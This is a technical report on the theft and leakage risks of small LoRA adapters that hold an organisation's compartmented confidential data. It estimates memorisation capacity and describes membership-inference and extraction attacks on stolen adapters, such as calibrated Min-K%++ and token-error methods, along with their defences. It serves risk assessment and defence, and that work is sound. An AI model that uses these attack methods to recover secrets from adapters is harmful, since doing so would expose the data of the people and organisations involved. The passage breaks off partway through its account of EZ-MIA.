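# Training-data leakage and theft risk of small adapters that hold compartmented secrets

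## What a compartment adapter is and what its thief would hold

A compartment adapter is a small file of numbers that adds one group's confidential knowledge to a language model shared by a whole organisation. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far, and generates text by repeatedly choosing from those probabilities. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training the model on a very large body of text. This first and most expensive round of training produces the base model. Several developers publish their base models' weights, so anyone can download a Llama, Mistral or Qwen model and run it privately.

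A base model contains nothing from an organisation's unpublished contracts or case files. One way to add this material is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights and produces a second model as large as the first. Training an adapter leaves the base model's weights fixed and adjusts only a small set of extra weights, which are stored in a separate file. The model can answer from the organisation's documents only when this file is attached.

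This separation appeals to organisations that already restrict who may read what. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a government agency with clearance levels and a clinic where doctors, technicians and administrators may see different records. A single model fine-tuned on all the records can reveal any of them to anyone who queries it, and cleverly worded prompts can override an instruction to withhold them. The paper therefore divides records into "security domains", each containing records that require the same credentials. A security domain is close to a compartment, which is a group of secrets open only to people and software agents with a stated need for them. Each compartment gets its own adapter, and the system attaches an adapter only for those cleared to use it.

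### How LoRA stores a change to a model

The most common kind of adapter is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft proposed it in *LoRA* (2021) as a way to store many customised versions of one very large model without needing a very large file for each.

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices. A matrix W with d_out rows and d_in columns turns a list of d_in numbers into a list of d_out numbers. LoRA freezes W and adds a correction to it. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, write the result as

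W + (a/r)BA

where B has d_out rows and r columns, A has r rows and d_in columns, and a is a fixed scaling constant. The number r is the rank, and it is small, often between 1 and 64. An input passes through W as before. Alongside, A squeezes the same input down to r numbers, B expands those to d_out numbers, and the model adds them, scaled, to the output of W. Training begins with B at zero, so at the outset the adapter changes nothing. Whatever the correction amounts to at the end is therefore the work of the fine-tuning run, and for someone who wants to know what was in the fine-tuning data, this is the part of the model to look at.

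B has r × d_out entries and A has r × d_in, so adapting one matrix takes r(d_in + d_out) parameters. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size in a model of 7 billion parameters, has about 16.8 million entries. Its correction at rank 16 has 16 × 8,192, or 131,072.

The same calculation works for a whole model. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, each with four matrices of that size and three larger ones that map between vectors of 4,096 and 11,008 numbers. At rank 16, the adapter adds about 1.25 million parameters per layer and about 40 million in total, the same figure Tan and colleagues give for a rank-16 LoRA on all linear layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. At two bytes per parameter, the adapter takes up about 80 MB and the whole model about 14 GB. How much secret information fits in 80 MB depends on how many bits an adapter can store per parameter.

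An adapter's file size depends a good deal on its rank and on which matrices it adapts. Hu and colleagues adapted the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 at rank 4, in only two matrices per layer, which cut the file stored for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred such adapters take up 3.5 GB, about 1% of the size of the base model they share.

An organisation can also merge an adapter into the model by computing W + (a/r)BA once and storing the sum. Merging speeds up the model's answers but hides very little. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting the correction from the merged weights recovers the original weights. Similarly, anyone with the merged weights and the original base model can subtract the base weights to recover the correction.

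### Dividing the data and choosing the adapter

*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a full system of this kind. In its example, a cardiologist and a finance officer at a hospital both ask what the average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist is cleared for appointment notes and patient records, so the answer draws on what patients paid. The finance officer is cleared for payroll and supply spending, so the answer gives the cost to the hospital, without any patient's details.

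In AdapterSwap, an organisation divides its documents by access category, then splits large categories further so that training on each piece takes little compute. It trains one LoRA adapter per piece, always on the same base model. Since each piece's information goes into only one adapter, the adapter takes on the access category of its data. If the organisation must later delete a document, it retrains only the adapter trained on that document.

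Choosing an adapter when a query arrives requires a second, smaller model. Fleshman and colleagues set aside some documents from each piece, turn them into vectors that represent their meaning, and fit a statistical model with one cluster per adapter. The system turns each new query into a vector in the same way and ranks the adapters by how well their clusters match it. It then rules out any adapter the user is not cleared for and attaches the best remaining match, or a combination of the best two or three.

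For their main experiments, Fleshman and colleagues used four base models of about 7 billion parameters, with rank-64 adapters on all linear layers and ten passes over the training data. Twenty-one public websites stood in for the access categories. Studies in this field usually rely on stand-ins because real access-controlled datasets are not public, as Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) note in *DOMBA*. Fleshman and colleagues report that the adapter has less than 0.1% as many parameters as the base model, which seems inconsistent with their settings. By the formula above, a rank-64 adapter on all linear layers of Llama-2-7B has about 160 million parameters, or about 2.4% of the base model's count, and takes up about 320 MB. The rank and the list of adapted matrices are therefore a more reliable basis than quoted percentages for estimating how much data a thief must carry.

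Later designs differ mostly in how they choose the adapter and how they handle people with several clearances, and both choices affect what there is to steal. The selector in AdapterSwap is fitted to samples from every category, so it is a small summary of all of them. *SEQR* (2025) rejects supervised training of a selector across protected silos because known attacks can extract information about the data from a trained model. It instead picks the adapter that responds most strongly to the query. *AC-LoRA* stores, with each adapter, vector representations of the documents it was trained on.

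For users with more than one clearance, Jayaraman and colleagues compare three arrangements. The system can switch on several adapters together and average their effects. It can merge the adapters in advance for each combination of clearances that actually occurs. Or the organisation can train a new adapter on the pooled data for each combination, which takes more computing and could in principle produce up to 2^n adapters for n compartments. With merged or newly trained combinations, one file holds several compartments' secrets, and the same secrets are stored in several files. Documents in different compartments can also contain the same secrets. Segal and colleagues, whose design blends the outputs of two models, require access levels that share secrets to go into the same partition, because dividing them does not protect a secret that is present on both sides.

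All these systems control access to the adapters. In the version that Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues describe for IBM in *Secure LLM inference*, each security domain has its own small adapters, and an access-controlled registry holds the sensitive data. A gateway checks the user's identity, role and clearance against a policy before any request reaches the model, and a user without clearance gets answers from the base model alone. Venkatesh and colleagues write that unauthorised users cannot reach restricted adapters "under any circumstances", but that can only be true of requests that pass through the gateway. In their proof that access control holds, Jayaraman and colleagues explicitly make the equivalent assumption that a surrounding system authenticates users and keeps records they cannot alter. Neither the claim nor the proof covers someone who copies an adapter file.

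### What an attacker can try to learn

Researchers who study leakage from trained models distinguish two aims an attacker may have. The first is membership inference, which means deciding whether a given text was in the training data. The attacker must already have the text, or a good guess at it, and gets a yes or no answer, usually with some chance of error. A yes can still be useful because it may confirm that a leaked memorandum is genuine, or that an agency holds a file on a named person.

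Data extraction means recovering training text that the attacker did not already have. This can be whole passages or one missing detail, such as an account number in an otherwise familiar form. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) lists a case between the two aims, where the attacker holds a document with a name blacked out and uses the model to rank candidate names.

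Jayaraman and colleagues also use membership inference to audit their adapters. If a membership test can easily tell a compartment's documents from those of other compartments while that compartment's adapter is active, they count this as evidence that the compartments are well separated. This reveals a tension in the whole design, because a thief who runs a membership test is looking for the same kind of signal.

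What an attacker can do towards either aim depends on their access. With white-box access, the attacker holds the weights and can read them all, compute the exact probability of any text, alter the model and try again without limit. Black-box access means only sending queries and reading answers. Shaaban and Elmahallawy assume a black-box attacker who never sees the weights or the adapter's parameters, but who may send large numbers of queries, adapt each to the last reply and use background knowledge about the people in the data. Some services also return token probabilities, which many membership tests need, but this still counts as black-box access.

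### Four thieves

A thief who has both the adapter and the base model has full white-box access. If the base model is public, stealing the adapter is enough to get this access, because the thief can download the base model. *VeilTune* (2026), a protocol that lets a data owner and a model owner fine-tune an adapter together without revealing their secrets to each other, assumes that the base weights and the adapter's shape and position in the model are public, and that only the adapter's values are secret. The thief can run membership tests and extraction attacks, or simply attach the adapter to the base model and ask questions about the compartment, which the adapter is designed to answer. No gateway checks these requests, no log records them, and the owner cannot revoke the stolen copy.

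A thief who takes only the adapter has the correction but lacks the model it corrects. This happens only if the base model is private, for instance because the organisation trained its own or bought one under confidential terms. The matrices A and B cannot produce a sentence by themselves, but training on the secrets has shaped them, so they may allow some inference about the subject matter. Relying on the thief not having the base model is also fragile, because the dimensions of the matrices narrow down which family of models the adapter fits, and widely used adapter software saves a small settings file beside the weights that normally names the base model. An owner who relies on this protection should ask how many other people have the base model.

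A thief with only query access does not take a file. They may be an outsider at a public interface, a member of staff without the clearance, or someone using a cleared colleague's stolen credentials. What they can learn depends first on whether the system attaches the adapter for them. In Shaaban and Elmahallawy's scheme, a secret key in the prompt selects the adapter that reveals private data. A stolen key works until the owner revokes it, and the scheme does not protect against misuse by a legitimate key holder. The owner still runs the system, so they can count, record and cut off queries.

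A thief who takes the whole adapter store gets every compartment at once. The thief usually also gets the selector, the table that matches clearances to adapters, any combined adapters and any stored document vectors, since these are likely to be kept nearby. Together they show what the organisation keeps secret from whom. A hundred rank-16 adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 8 GB, less than the base model they attach to, so they can be copied quickly. The server that answers queries may also hold several adapters in memory at once. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) protects a single adapter inside hardware-isolated memory, but leaves the isolation of several owners' adapters on one shared base model to future work.

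The owner needs to know what each of these thieves would learn, and how reliably. The owner must also choose beforehand between training compartment adapters and training one pooled adapter on all the secrets. A thief who steals the pooled adapter gets something from every compartment, while one who steals a single compartment adapter gets at most the compartments whose data went into it. However, the compartment adapter may hold those secrets more completely, because they do not share its capacity with secrets from other compartments. If all the compartment adapters are stored in one place under one administrator's password, separating them may do nothing to protect against a thief who takes the whole store.

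Most of the relevant measurements come from open models of up to about 8 billion parameters. The file-size formula holds for a model of any size, but leakage rates may differ in larger models, so an organisation with a much larger base model should treat the published rates as a guide to what to test.

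## Estimating how much secret information an adapter can hold

A rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 80 MB, but the owner cannot tell from the file's size how much of the training data is inside. Part of what an adapter learns, such as how a contract is laid out, is general and would be much the same for any similar set of documents. The owner needs to know how much information an adapter can hold about the secrets themselves. Researchers have recently begun to measure this capacity in bits by training models on text that has no patterns to learn.

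### Counting memorised bits

One bit specifies a choice between two equally likely options. A random eight-digit number is one of about 90 million possibilities, so specifying it takes about 26.4 bits.

A language model can be used to compress text. It assigns a text x a probability p(x), and arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can use the model's probabilities to encode x in about ℓ(x) = −log₂ p(x) bits. ℓ(x) is the text's codelength, which is shorter when the text is more probable under the model.

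If training shortens a text's codelength, the model has gained information that helps to reproduce the text, but with natural text it is hard to tell what that information is. A model trained on a hundred supply contracts encodes each of them in fewer bits, partly because it has learned how such contracts are usually worded and partly because it has stored their particular terms, which are the only secret part.

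Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on sequences of tokens picked uniformly at random, so that neither grammar nor other sequences could help predict a given sequence. If a trained model can encode a sequence in fewer bits than a model with no information about it would need (the sequence's true entropy), the saving must be information about that sequence stored during training.

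Tan and colleagues apply the same method to adapters. They define the memorised bits of a sequence as

m(x) = max(0, −log₂ Q(x) − ℓ(x))

where Q is the distribution from which they drew x, and ℓ(x) is the codelength under the base model with the adapter attached. Each of their sequences has 64 tokens, picked from a set of 2,048. A token therefore carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and a sequence carries 704. If the adapted model encodes a sequence in 104 bits, the adapter has memorised 600 bits of it. Adding up m(x) over the training set gives the total stored. Tan and colleagues repeat the training with larger datasets, and take the largest total as the adapter's capacity. As a check, they also scored 1,024 random sequences that the adapter had never seen, and these averaged less than 0.25 memorised bits each.

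The formula tends to undercount. A pretrained model has been trained on ordinary language, so it initially encodes random tokens inefficiently. Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, needs 1,068 bits on average for a 704-bit sequence. The formula counts nothing until the adapter has removed those 364 excess bits, so a partly learned sequence can score zero.

### What an adapter stores per parameter

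Morris and colleagues found that whole models trained from scratch, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, have a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the bits in a weight file hold no training data. The figure also depends on the task and the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar test with random labels, which gave only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter.

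Tan and colleagues ran their longest experiments on a base model with 2.2 million parameters, small enough to make 256,000 training steps practical. They placed adapters on attention layers, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and on MLP layers, which process each position separately.

| What they trained | Trainable parameters | Bits per parameter, 16,000 steps | Bits per parameter, 256,000 steps |
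|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.95 |
| LoRA, rank 16, all layers | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.40 |
| LoRA, rank 5, MLP only | 38,000 | 2.61 | 3.06 |
| LoRA, rank 3, all layers | 37,000 | 2.42 | 2.99 |
| LoRA, rank 8, attention only | 37,000 | 1.35 | 2.03 |
| LoRA, rank 1, all layers | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.39 |

LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. The rank-16 adapter came within 14% of full fine-tuning on this measure, so an adapter holds less information than a full model mainly because it has fewer parameters.

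The rank-16 adapter has 16 times as many parameters as the rank-1 adapter but stored about 23 times as many bits. The MLP adapter stored about 1.5 times as many bits as the attention adapter, with nearly the same number of parameters. The gap was wider on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the MLP adapter stored 2.27 bits per parameter and the attention adapter stored 0.53. Some of that gap may come from attention adapters being harder to train, since training was short and the attention adapter stored nothing at a higher learning rate.

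The base model's knowledge of language did not increase the adapter's capacity. When Tan and colleagues attached a rank-16 adapter to a base model with random weights, it at first stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the random model's output layer could not produce confident predictions. After they added one trainable number to scale the outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, more than the 2.96 on the pretrained model with the same change.

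There is less evidence from models that people use in practice. A rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B stored 2.22 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps and 2.53 after 64,000. One on Qwen2.5-1.5B stored 2.00 after 16,000 steps. All these figures were still rising when training stopped. Adapters on three models from the older Pythia family stored only 0.73 to 1.32 bits per parameter. Nobody in this work measured a base model above 1.5 billion parameters, so applying these figures to a 7-billion-parameter model is an extrapolation.

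Real secrets are also not long runs of random tokens, although passwords, keys and account numbers come close. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) reports that models memorised random strings placed inside ordinary text in the same way as strings on their own. This gives some support for applying the random-token results to a key quoted in a memo. A very small number of parameters can also hold exact data if trained for long enough. In *Memorization for Good* (2023), GPT-2 memorised random orderings of bytes with 1,000 free parameters, in under 1,000 passes over the data. For harder messages, extra parameters mostly made memorisation faster.

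### From bits to pages of text

An adapter's capacity is its number of trainable parameters multiplied by the bits stored per parameter. At 2 bits for each of its 40 million parameters, the rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model can hold 80 million bits, or 10 MB of incompressible data. Tan and colleagues make the same estimate and call it a lower bound. If the 3.4 bits per parameter they measured for rank 16 on the tiny model also held for the larger one, the adapter could store 17 MB.

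Ordinary text can be compressed, so an adapter can hold more of it. If each token carries h bits that the base model cannot already predict, the adapter has room for Nb/h tokens. The value of h depends on the documents and the base model. Tan and colleagues' two small base models had average losses of 3.28 and 2.87 nats per token, the usual unit in machine learning, on unseen Wikipedia text. Dividing by ln 2 gives 4.7 and 4.1 bits per token. A larger model predicts text better, but it uses longer tokens, which carry more information.

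Assuming 4 bits per token, 80 million bits could hold 20 million tokens, or 40,000 pages at 500 tokens a page. The total would be 10 million tokens at 8 bits per token and 40 million at 2 bits. The same space could hold about 310,000 random 256-bit encryption keys, which cannot be compressed.

Many compartments will be much smaller than this. Under the same assumption, a compartment with a million tokens contains about 4 million bits, which is 5% of the rank-16 adapter's estimated capacity. Even a rank-1 adapter on the same layers has about 2.5 million parameters and room for about 5 million bits. An owner therefore cannot assume that a small adapter lacks the capacity to hold the compartment's contents.

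An 80 MB adapter file cannot hold more than 80 MB of information. The 10 MB estimate is a more realistic ceiling for ordinary training, though better training methods might raise it. Neither figure predicts what an attacker would recover, which depends on how much information the adapter stored during training, how much of it is secret, and the attack used.

### How much of the space training fills

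The capacity experiments trained adapters to store as much as possible, but organisations normally train them to do a task. Tan and colleagues compared two common ways of doing this. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce target answers token by token. In GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. GRPO never shows the model the target answer.

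Tan and colleagues trained the same rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct both ways, with three passes over 2,000 prompts. Most prompts contained an invented personnel record and asked for one field, so the model could copy the answer from the prompt. The training set also included canaries, which are made-up secrets used to measure leakage. A canary prompt might ask for a certain user's code, which appeared only as the target answer. An adapter could get the code right only by storing it or guessing.

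| Planted secret | Copies in the training set | Times seen in three passes | Bits stored by SFT | Bits stored by GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit code (6.6 bits) | 4 | 12 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Two-digit code (6.6 bits) | 16 or 64 | 48 or 192 | almost all | 0 |
| Eight-digit identifier (26.4 bits) | 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Eight-digit identifier (26.4 bits) | 4 | 12 | 18.9 | 0 |
| Eight-digit identifier (26.4 bits) | 16 | 48 | 23.8 | 0 |

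SFT stored 92% of the bits of the two-digit codes and 60% of the bits of the eight-digit identifiers. With one copy in the training set, an identifier was still missing about 22 bits, so the model had about a one in 4 million chance of giving the right answer. With four copies the chance was about one in 180, and with sixteen about one in six. An account number that appears once in a compartment is therefore much safer than one printed on every letter, at least after three passes over the data. More passes should have a similar effect to more copies.

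GRPO stored nothing because the model almost never produced the secrets. Each reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information, and only about the answer the model sampled. The model never sampled the right eight-digit identifier. For a two-digit code with 64 copies, it wrote 1,536 answers during training, and at most 10 were right. The average codelength of these codes fell from 9.1 to 8.9 bits, still above the 6.6 bits of a uniform guess, so the formula counts no stored bits.

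Reinforcement learning does store answers that the model already produces often. Tan and colleagues showed this with three-digit addition, where the base model was right 77% of the time and both SFT and GRPO raised this to about 94%. The true entropy of these answers is unknown, so they measured how much more an adapter compressed the answers it had trained on than comparable answers it had not seen. They then subtracted the same gap in control adapters trained on other sums. This left about 193 bits specific to the training examples for SFT and about 57 for GRPO. The controls varied a good deal between runs, so the ratio of roughly three to one is approximate. GRPO's total was above zero because the model often sampled the correct sum, and each time the reward reinforced the whole answer.

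GRPO is therefore less likely to store a compartment's secret if the model would never guess it than if the model already produces it. An adapter that first learned the secrets through SFT may well produce them often, and further training with GRPO could then reinforce them. Tan and colleagues warn that GRPO might store more in such tasks. Their comparison covers only two synthetic tasks and one small model, and the learning rate for SFT was ten times that for GRPO, although both rates were standard.

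The addition task also shows that an adapter can store far less than its capacity. The adapter had 2.2 million parameters, enough for about 4.4 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. SFT used 193 bits for details of its training examples, less than one part in 20,000 of that capacity. Addition involves little to memorise, so a set of case files would use much more.

### When recall fails before the space is full

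An organisation that stores documents in adapters wants the model to answer questions about them correctly. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, tested how much an adapter can recall in this sense, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. One dataset, PhoneBook, contains invented names and telephone numbers, and an answer counts only if every digit is right. Another contains false statements that contradict what the base model learned, such as "Paris is in Italy". They varied the adapter's rank from 2 to 1,024 and the amount of text from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens.

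At each rank, recall stayed high up to a certain amount of text and then fell sharply. A higher rank raised this limit, but not in proportion to the extra parameters. Back and colleagues measured efficiency as the largest amount of text an adapter could recall above a chosen accuracy, divided by its number of parameters. Efficiency peaked at low ranks, around 4. They then split 64,000 tokens of PhoneBook among eight rank-4 adapters and compared these with one rank-32 adapter trained on all the text, keeping the total number of parameters the same. The eight small adapters kept high accuracy, provided the system always chose the right one, while the large adapter did not.

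This appears to contradict Tan and colleagues, who found that storage per parameter rises with rank. The two results are compatible if the large adapter wasn't trained enough to use its capacity. By the LoRA size formula, a rank-32 adapter on all linear layers of Llama-3.1-8B has about 84 million parameters, which could store 168 million bits at 2 bits each. Even if every PhoneBook token were chosen at random from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000, the 64,000 tokens would contain only about 1.1 million bits. The large adapter therefore failed on data that needed less than 1% of its estimated capacity.

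Back and colleagues report training for 1,500 steps with eight examples per step, or 12,000 examples. If an entry takes about 30 tokens, the full dataset has about 2,100 entries, and the large adapter was trained on each one five or six times. A small adapter had only an eighth of the entries, so with the same number of steps it was trained on each about 45 times. Tan and colleagues' results with planted identifiers suggest how much this repetition can matter, since SFT stored only 4.5 of 26.4 bits after three repetitions but 23.8 after 48.

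In *How LoRA Remembers?*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence that longer training helps. They trained adapters on PhoneBook until the loss levelled off, attaching each to a single layer of the model. On Qwen3-8B, a rank-32 adapter recalled an average of 99.5% of the numbers across datasets of up to about 3,200 entries. So several small adapters can store more per parameter than one large adapter when each gets the same number of training steps, but the large one could probably catch up with more training. If an organisation trains every adapter with the same default settings, a compartment adapter will probably hold a more complete copy of its secrets than a pooled adapter would.

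Choosing and combining adapters lowered accuracy further. Back and colleagues trained a separate adapter on the introduction of each of 15 recent research papers, then picked an adapter for each question by comparing the question with the papers. Wrong choices lowered accuracy below that of a single adapter trained on all the papers. When they merged adapters instead, accuracy fell steadily as the number merged rose from one to five. These losses matter less to a thief who has the files and can try each adapter in turn.

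The form of the training text also affects what an adapter can answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, adapters trained on the original text of the papers scored 3.2 out of 10 on questions about those papers. Adapters of the same rank trained on 40 question-and-answer pairs per paper scored 5.9, and adding summaries and rewritten versions raised the score to 6.8. Preparing documents this way makes an adapter more useful to an organisation, but it also lets a thief learn more by questioning the adapter.

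Xu and colleagues looked for a general rule relating rank to memorisation. They trained adapters on passages ranging from ordinary prose to entirely random tokens, and on PhoneBook, and measured how far training reduced the average loss per token. The reduction closely followed

ΔL = C · r^α · ℓ^(−β) + b

where r is the rank, ℓ is here the length of the text in tokens, and C, α, β and b are constants fitted to the model and data. Apart from the constant b, each doubling of the rank multiplies the gain by a fixed factor, and each doubling of the length divides it by another. The formula explained more than 98% of the variation in every setting. Xu and colleagues fitted it only to text that the adapter had not yet fully learned, with adapters on one or two layers of 8-billion-parameter models, so it may not hold for larger models.

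A model can have a low average loss on a text and still fail to recite it. The usual test of recitation is greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its most probable next token. Greedy decoding is certain to pick the correct token if that token's probability is above 0.5, which corresponds to a codelength of less than one bit. Below 0.5, another token may be more probable, and one wrong token changes the context for everything after it. Xu and colleagues found that the correct token's probability stayed below 0.5 at a few positions, even at high ranks. In one set of experiments, a single position accounted for 28% of first errors.

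They then concentrated training on tokens that had not yet reached the threshold. On Llama-3.1-8B, average PhoneBook recall at rank 64 rose from 59% with standard SFT to 100% with the better of their two methods. The adapter was the same size in both cases, so it already had enough capacity under standard SFT.

An adapter can therefore hold nearly all the information in a passage and still make mistakes when prompted to reproduce it. If its owner prompts it for the passage and gets the wrong words back, that is only weak evidence that the passage is not there. Morris and colleagues could not extract any test passage word for word from some of the models they trained, yet a simple membership test on those models scored 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

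## Testing whether a known document was in the training data

Even if a thief cannot make an adapter reproduce a document, they may be able to use membership inference to tell whether a text they already have was in its training data. With a compartment adapter, a positive result on a leaked memo shows which group has the memo and confirms that it is genuine.

The test can reveal a secret even when the candidate text is public. A competitor could collect published papers on a dozen experimental drugs and test which of them were used to train a research team's adapter. The team's choice of papers is confidential, and it would show which drugs the team is pursuing.

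### Scoring a candidate text

The simplest score is the model's loss on the text. This is the average of −log p over the text's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each token based on the ones before it. It equals the text's codelength per token, in nats rather than bits. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a low loss suggests that the text was one of them.

A low loss can also mean that the text is easy to predict. A standard liability clause has a low loss under almost any language model, while a page of laboratory notes may have a high loss even after training. One way to reduce this problem is to ignore the easy tokens. A test called Min-K% averages −log p over only the least probable tokens in the text, for example the lowest 20%. Min-K%++ also allows for how uncertain the model was at each position. It replaces log p with

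z = (log p − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities of the tokens that could have come next. A surname usually has a low probability, but this is unremarkable where thousands of names were possible. It stands out only where the model was confident of something else.

Calibration corrects for difficulty by comparing two models. If S is a score that is lower for familiar text, as the loss is, the calibrated score is

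S(x; base) − S(x; adapted).

If the score is higher for familiar text, the attacker reverses the subtraction. Suppose an adapter lowers the loss on a liability clause outside its training data from 1.2 to 1.0, and the loss on a memo it was trained on from 3.4 to 2.7. A test based on loss alone would wrongly pick the clause, because its loss is lower. The calibrated scores are 0.2 for the clause and 0.7 for the memo, which correctly identifies the memo. If the memo has 500 tokens, the adapter has shortened its codelength by about 505 bits.

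An attacker normally has to find or build the second model. In the full likelihood ratio attack, they train many "shadow" models, which takes a lot of computing and a supply of data similar to the secret data. Someone who can run a stolen adapter needs neither, because they already have the base model it runs on. Detaching the adapter leaves that model as it was before it learned the secrets. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) compared this reference with models fine-tuned on similar news stories or on the target model's own output. The paper's strongest test worked best with the base model as the reference.

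An attacker with only query access may be able to make the same comparison. In the system that Venkatesh and colleagues describe, users without clearance get answers from the base model alone. If such a service also returned token probabilities, someone with a stolen credential could query it with and without the credential and subtract one set of probabilities from the other.

### Measuring hits and false alarms

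The attacker turns a score into a yes or no by choosing a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of training texts (members) that score above it, and the false-positive rate is the share of other texts (non-members) that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting one rate against the other for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) is a common measure of how good the test is. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

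The AUC includes thresholds that no attacker would use, such as those that flag half of all non-members, so researchers also report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, usually 1% or 0.1%. A test can do better on one measure and worse on the other. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) reports a test that had an AUC of 0.860 on an adapter trained on news articles and found 19.7% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. On another adapter, trained on emails from the energy company Enron, the AUC was higher, at 0.886, but the test found only 3.3% of members. This happens when a few non-members get very high scores. Emails often quote one another, so some of the non-member emails may have contained text the adapter was trained on.

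### Fifteen tests on LoRA adapters

Ran and colleagues carried out the broadest of these studies on LoRA. They trained adapters for GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), Pythia (2.8 billion) and Llama-2 (7 billion). They used 10,000 news articles with category labels (AG News), 10,000 chatbot conversations (OAsst) and 8,000 medical exam questions (MedQA). The adapters were small, with rank 4 on all linear layers, or about 10 million parameters on Llama-2. Training lasted three epochs, or passes over the data. For each adapter, they ran fifteen tests on 512 members and 512 non-members from the same source.

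| Test on Llama-2 adapters | AG News | OAsst | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.648 | 0.530 | 0.600 |
| Loss, calibrated by the base model | 0.705 | 0.583 | 0.609 |
| Size of the loss gradient on the adapter's weights | 0.669 | 0.546 | 0.600 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.735 | 0.687 | 0.689 |
| Min-K%++, calibrated by the base model | 0.765 | 0.721 | 0.775 |

The figures are AUCs. Calibrated Min-K%++ was the best test on all three datasets, and it uses only token probabilities, while the gradient test requires the weights. So in these experiments, having the file helped mainly because the attacker could compute probabilities freely and without being logged.

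The smaller models leaked less, with a highest AUC of 0.721 for Pythia and 0.603 for GPT-2 XL. Calibration sometimes made a test slightly worse on GPT-2 XL. The study reports only AUCs, and it could not have measured detection at a 0.1% false-positive rate because 0.1% of 512 non-members is about half a document.

Overfitting, where a model does better on its training data than on similar unseen data, makes membership easier to detect. When Ran and colleagues extended training to ten epochs, the best AUC approached 1.0, especially for Llama-2. They regard three epochs as more realistic because the loss on unseen validation data was still low then. At three epochs, the average loss on MedQA was only 0.021 higher on validation data than on training data, yet the AUC was 0.775. An owner who only compares training and validation loss could therefore conclude that such an adapter was safe when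 it wasn't.

### Which layers leak, and what reduces the leak

Ran and colleagues also varied which layers the adapter changes, adjusting the rank to keep the number of trained parameters roughly constant. Each MLP layer in Llama-2 has "up" and "gate" matrices, which expand the model's internal vector, and a "down" matrix, which shrinks it again. On AG News, the best AUC was 0.706 when the adapter changed only the gate matrices, 0.597 when it changed only the attention layers' query, key and value matrices, and 0.585 when it changed only the down matrices. In Pythia and GPT-2 XL, which have no gate matrices, adapters on the up matrices also gave a higher AUC than adapters on the down matrices.

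This partly matches Tan and colleagues' finding that their MLP adapters stored more per parameter than their attention adapters, though the low figure for the down matrices fits less well. An adapter's capacity alone therefore does not determine how easily an attacker can detect what it was trained on.

The study then tested four defences on Llama-2. The table shows the best AUC that any test achieved against three of them.

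| Training | AG News | OAsst | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, with 5% dropout | 0.765 | 0.721 | 0.775 |
| Weight decay of 0.1 | 0.766 | 0.721 | 0.777 |
| 85% dropout | 0.686 | 0.663 | 0.736 |
| 95% dropout | 0.610 | 0.611 | 0.691 |
| No adapter on the up matrices | 0.706 | 0.679 | 0.734 |
| No adapter on the gate matrices | 0.685 | 0.672 | 0.710 |
| No adapter on either | 0.620 | 0.628 | 0.654 |

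Weight decay, which penalises large weights, made no difference to leakage. Dropout, which switches off a random part of the trainable network at each training step, helped only at rates far above the usual 5%. At 95%, the validation loss on MedQA rose only from 0.950 to 0.959. Leaving out the up and gate matrices had a similar effect on leakage, but reduced performance slightly on AG News and OAsst and moderately on MedQA. Differential privacy brought the best AUC down to 0.54 or less but made the models clearly worse.

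MedQA was the hardest of the three datasets to protect. It is also the most similar to a compartment's data, because the adapter has to learn specialist facts as well as a format. An owner should therefore test these defences on the compartment's own documents before relying on them. Their performance also depends on the attack, and Ilić and colleagues have since published a stronger one.

### Looking at the tokens the model gets wrong

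EZ-MIA uses only the positions where the adapted model's top choice of token is wrong. A training step raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The increase is 18 times as large when p is 0.10 as when it is 0.95. Training on a text therefore has its largest effect where the model was predicting badly, and the correct token may become much more probable without becoming the top choice.

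The attacker runs the candidate text through the base model and the adapted model, and records the log-probability of every token under each. At each error position, the attacker computes the change

δ = log p(adapted) − log p(base).

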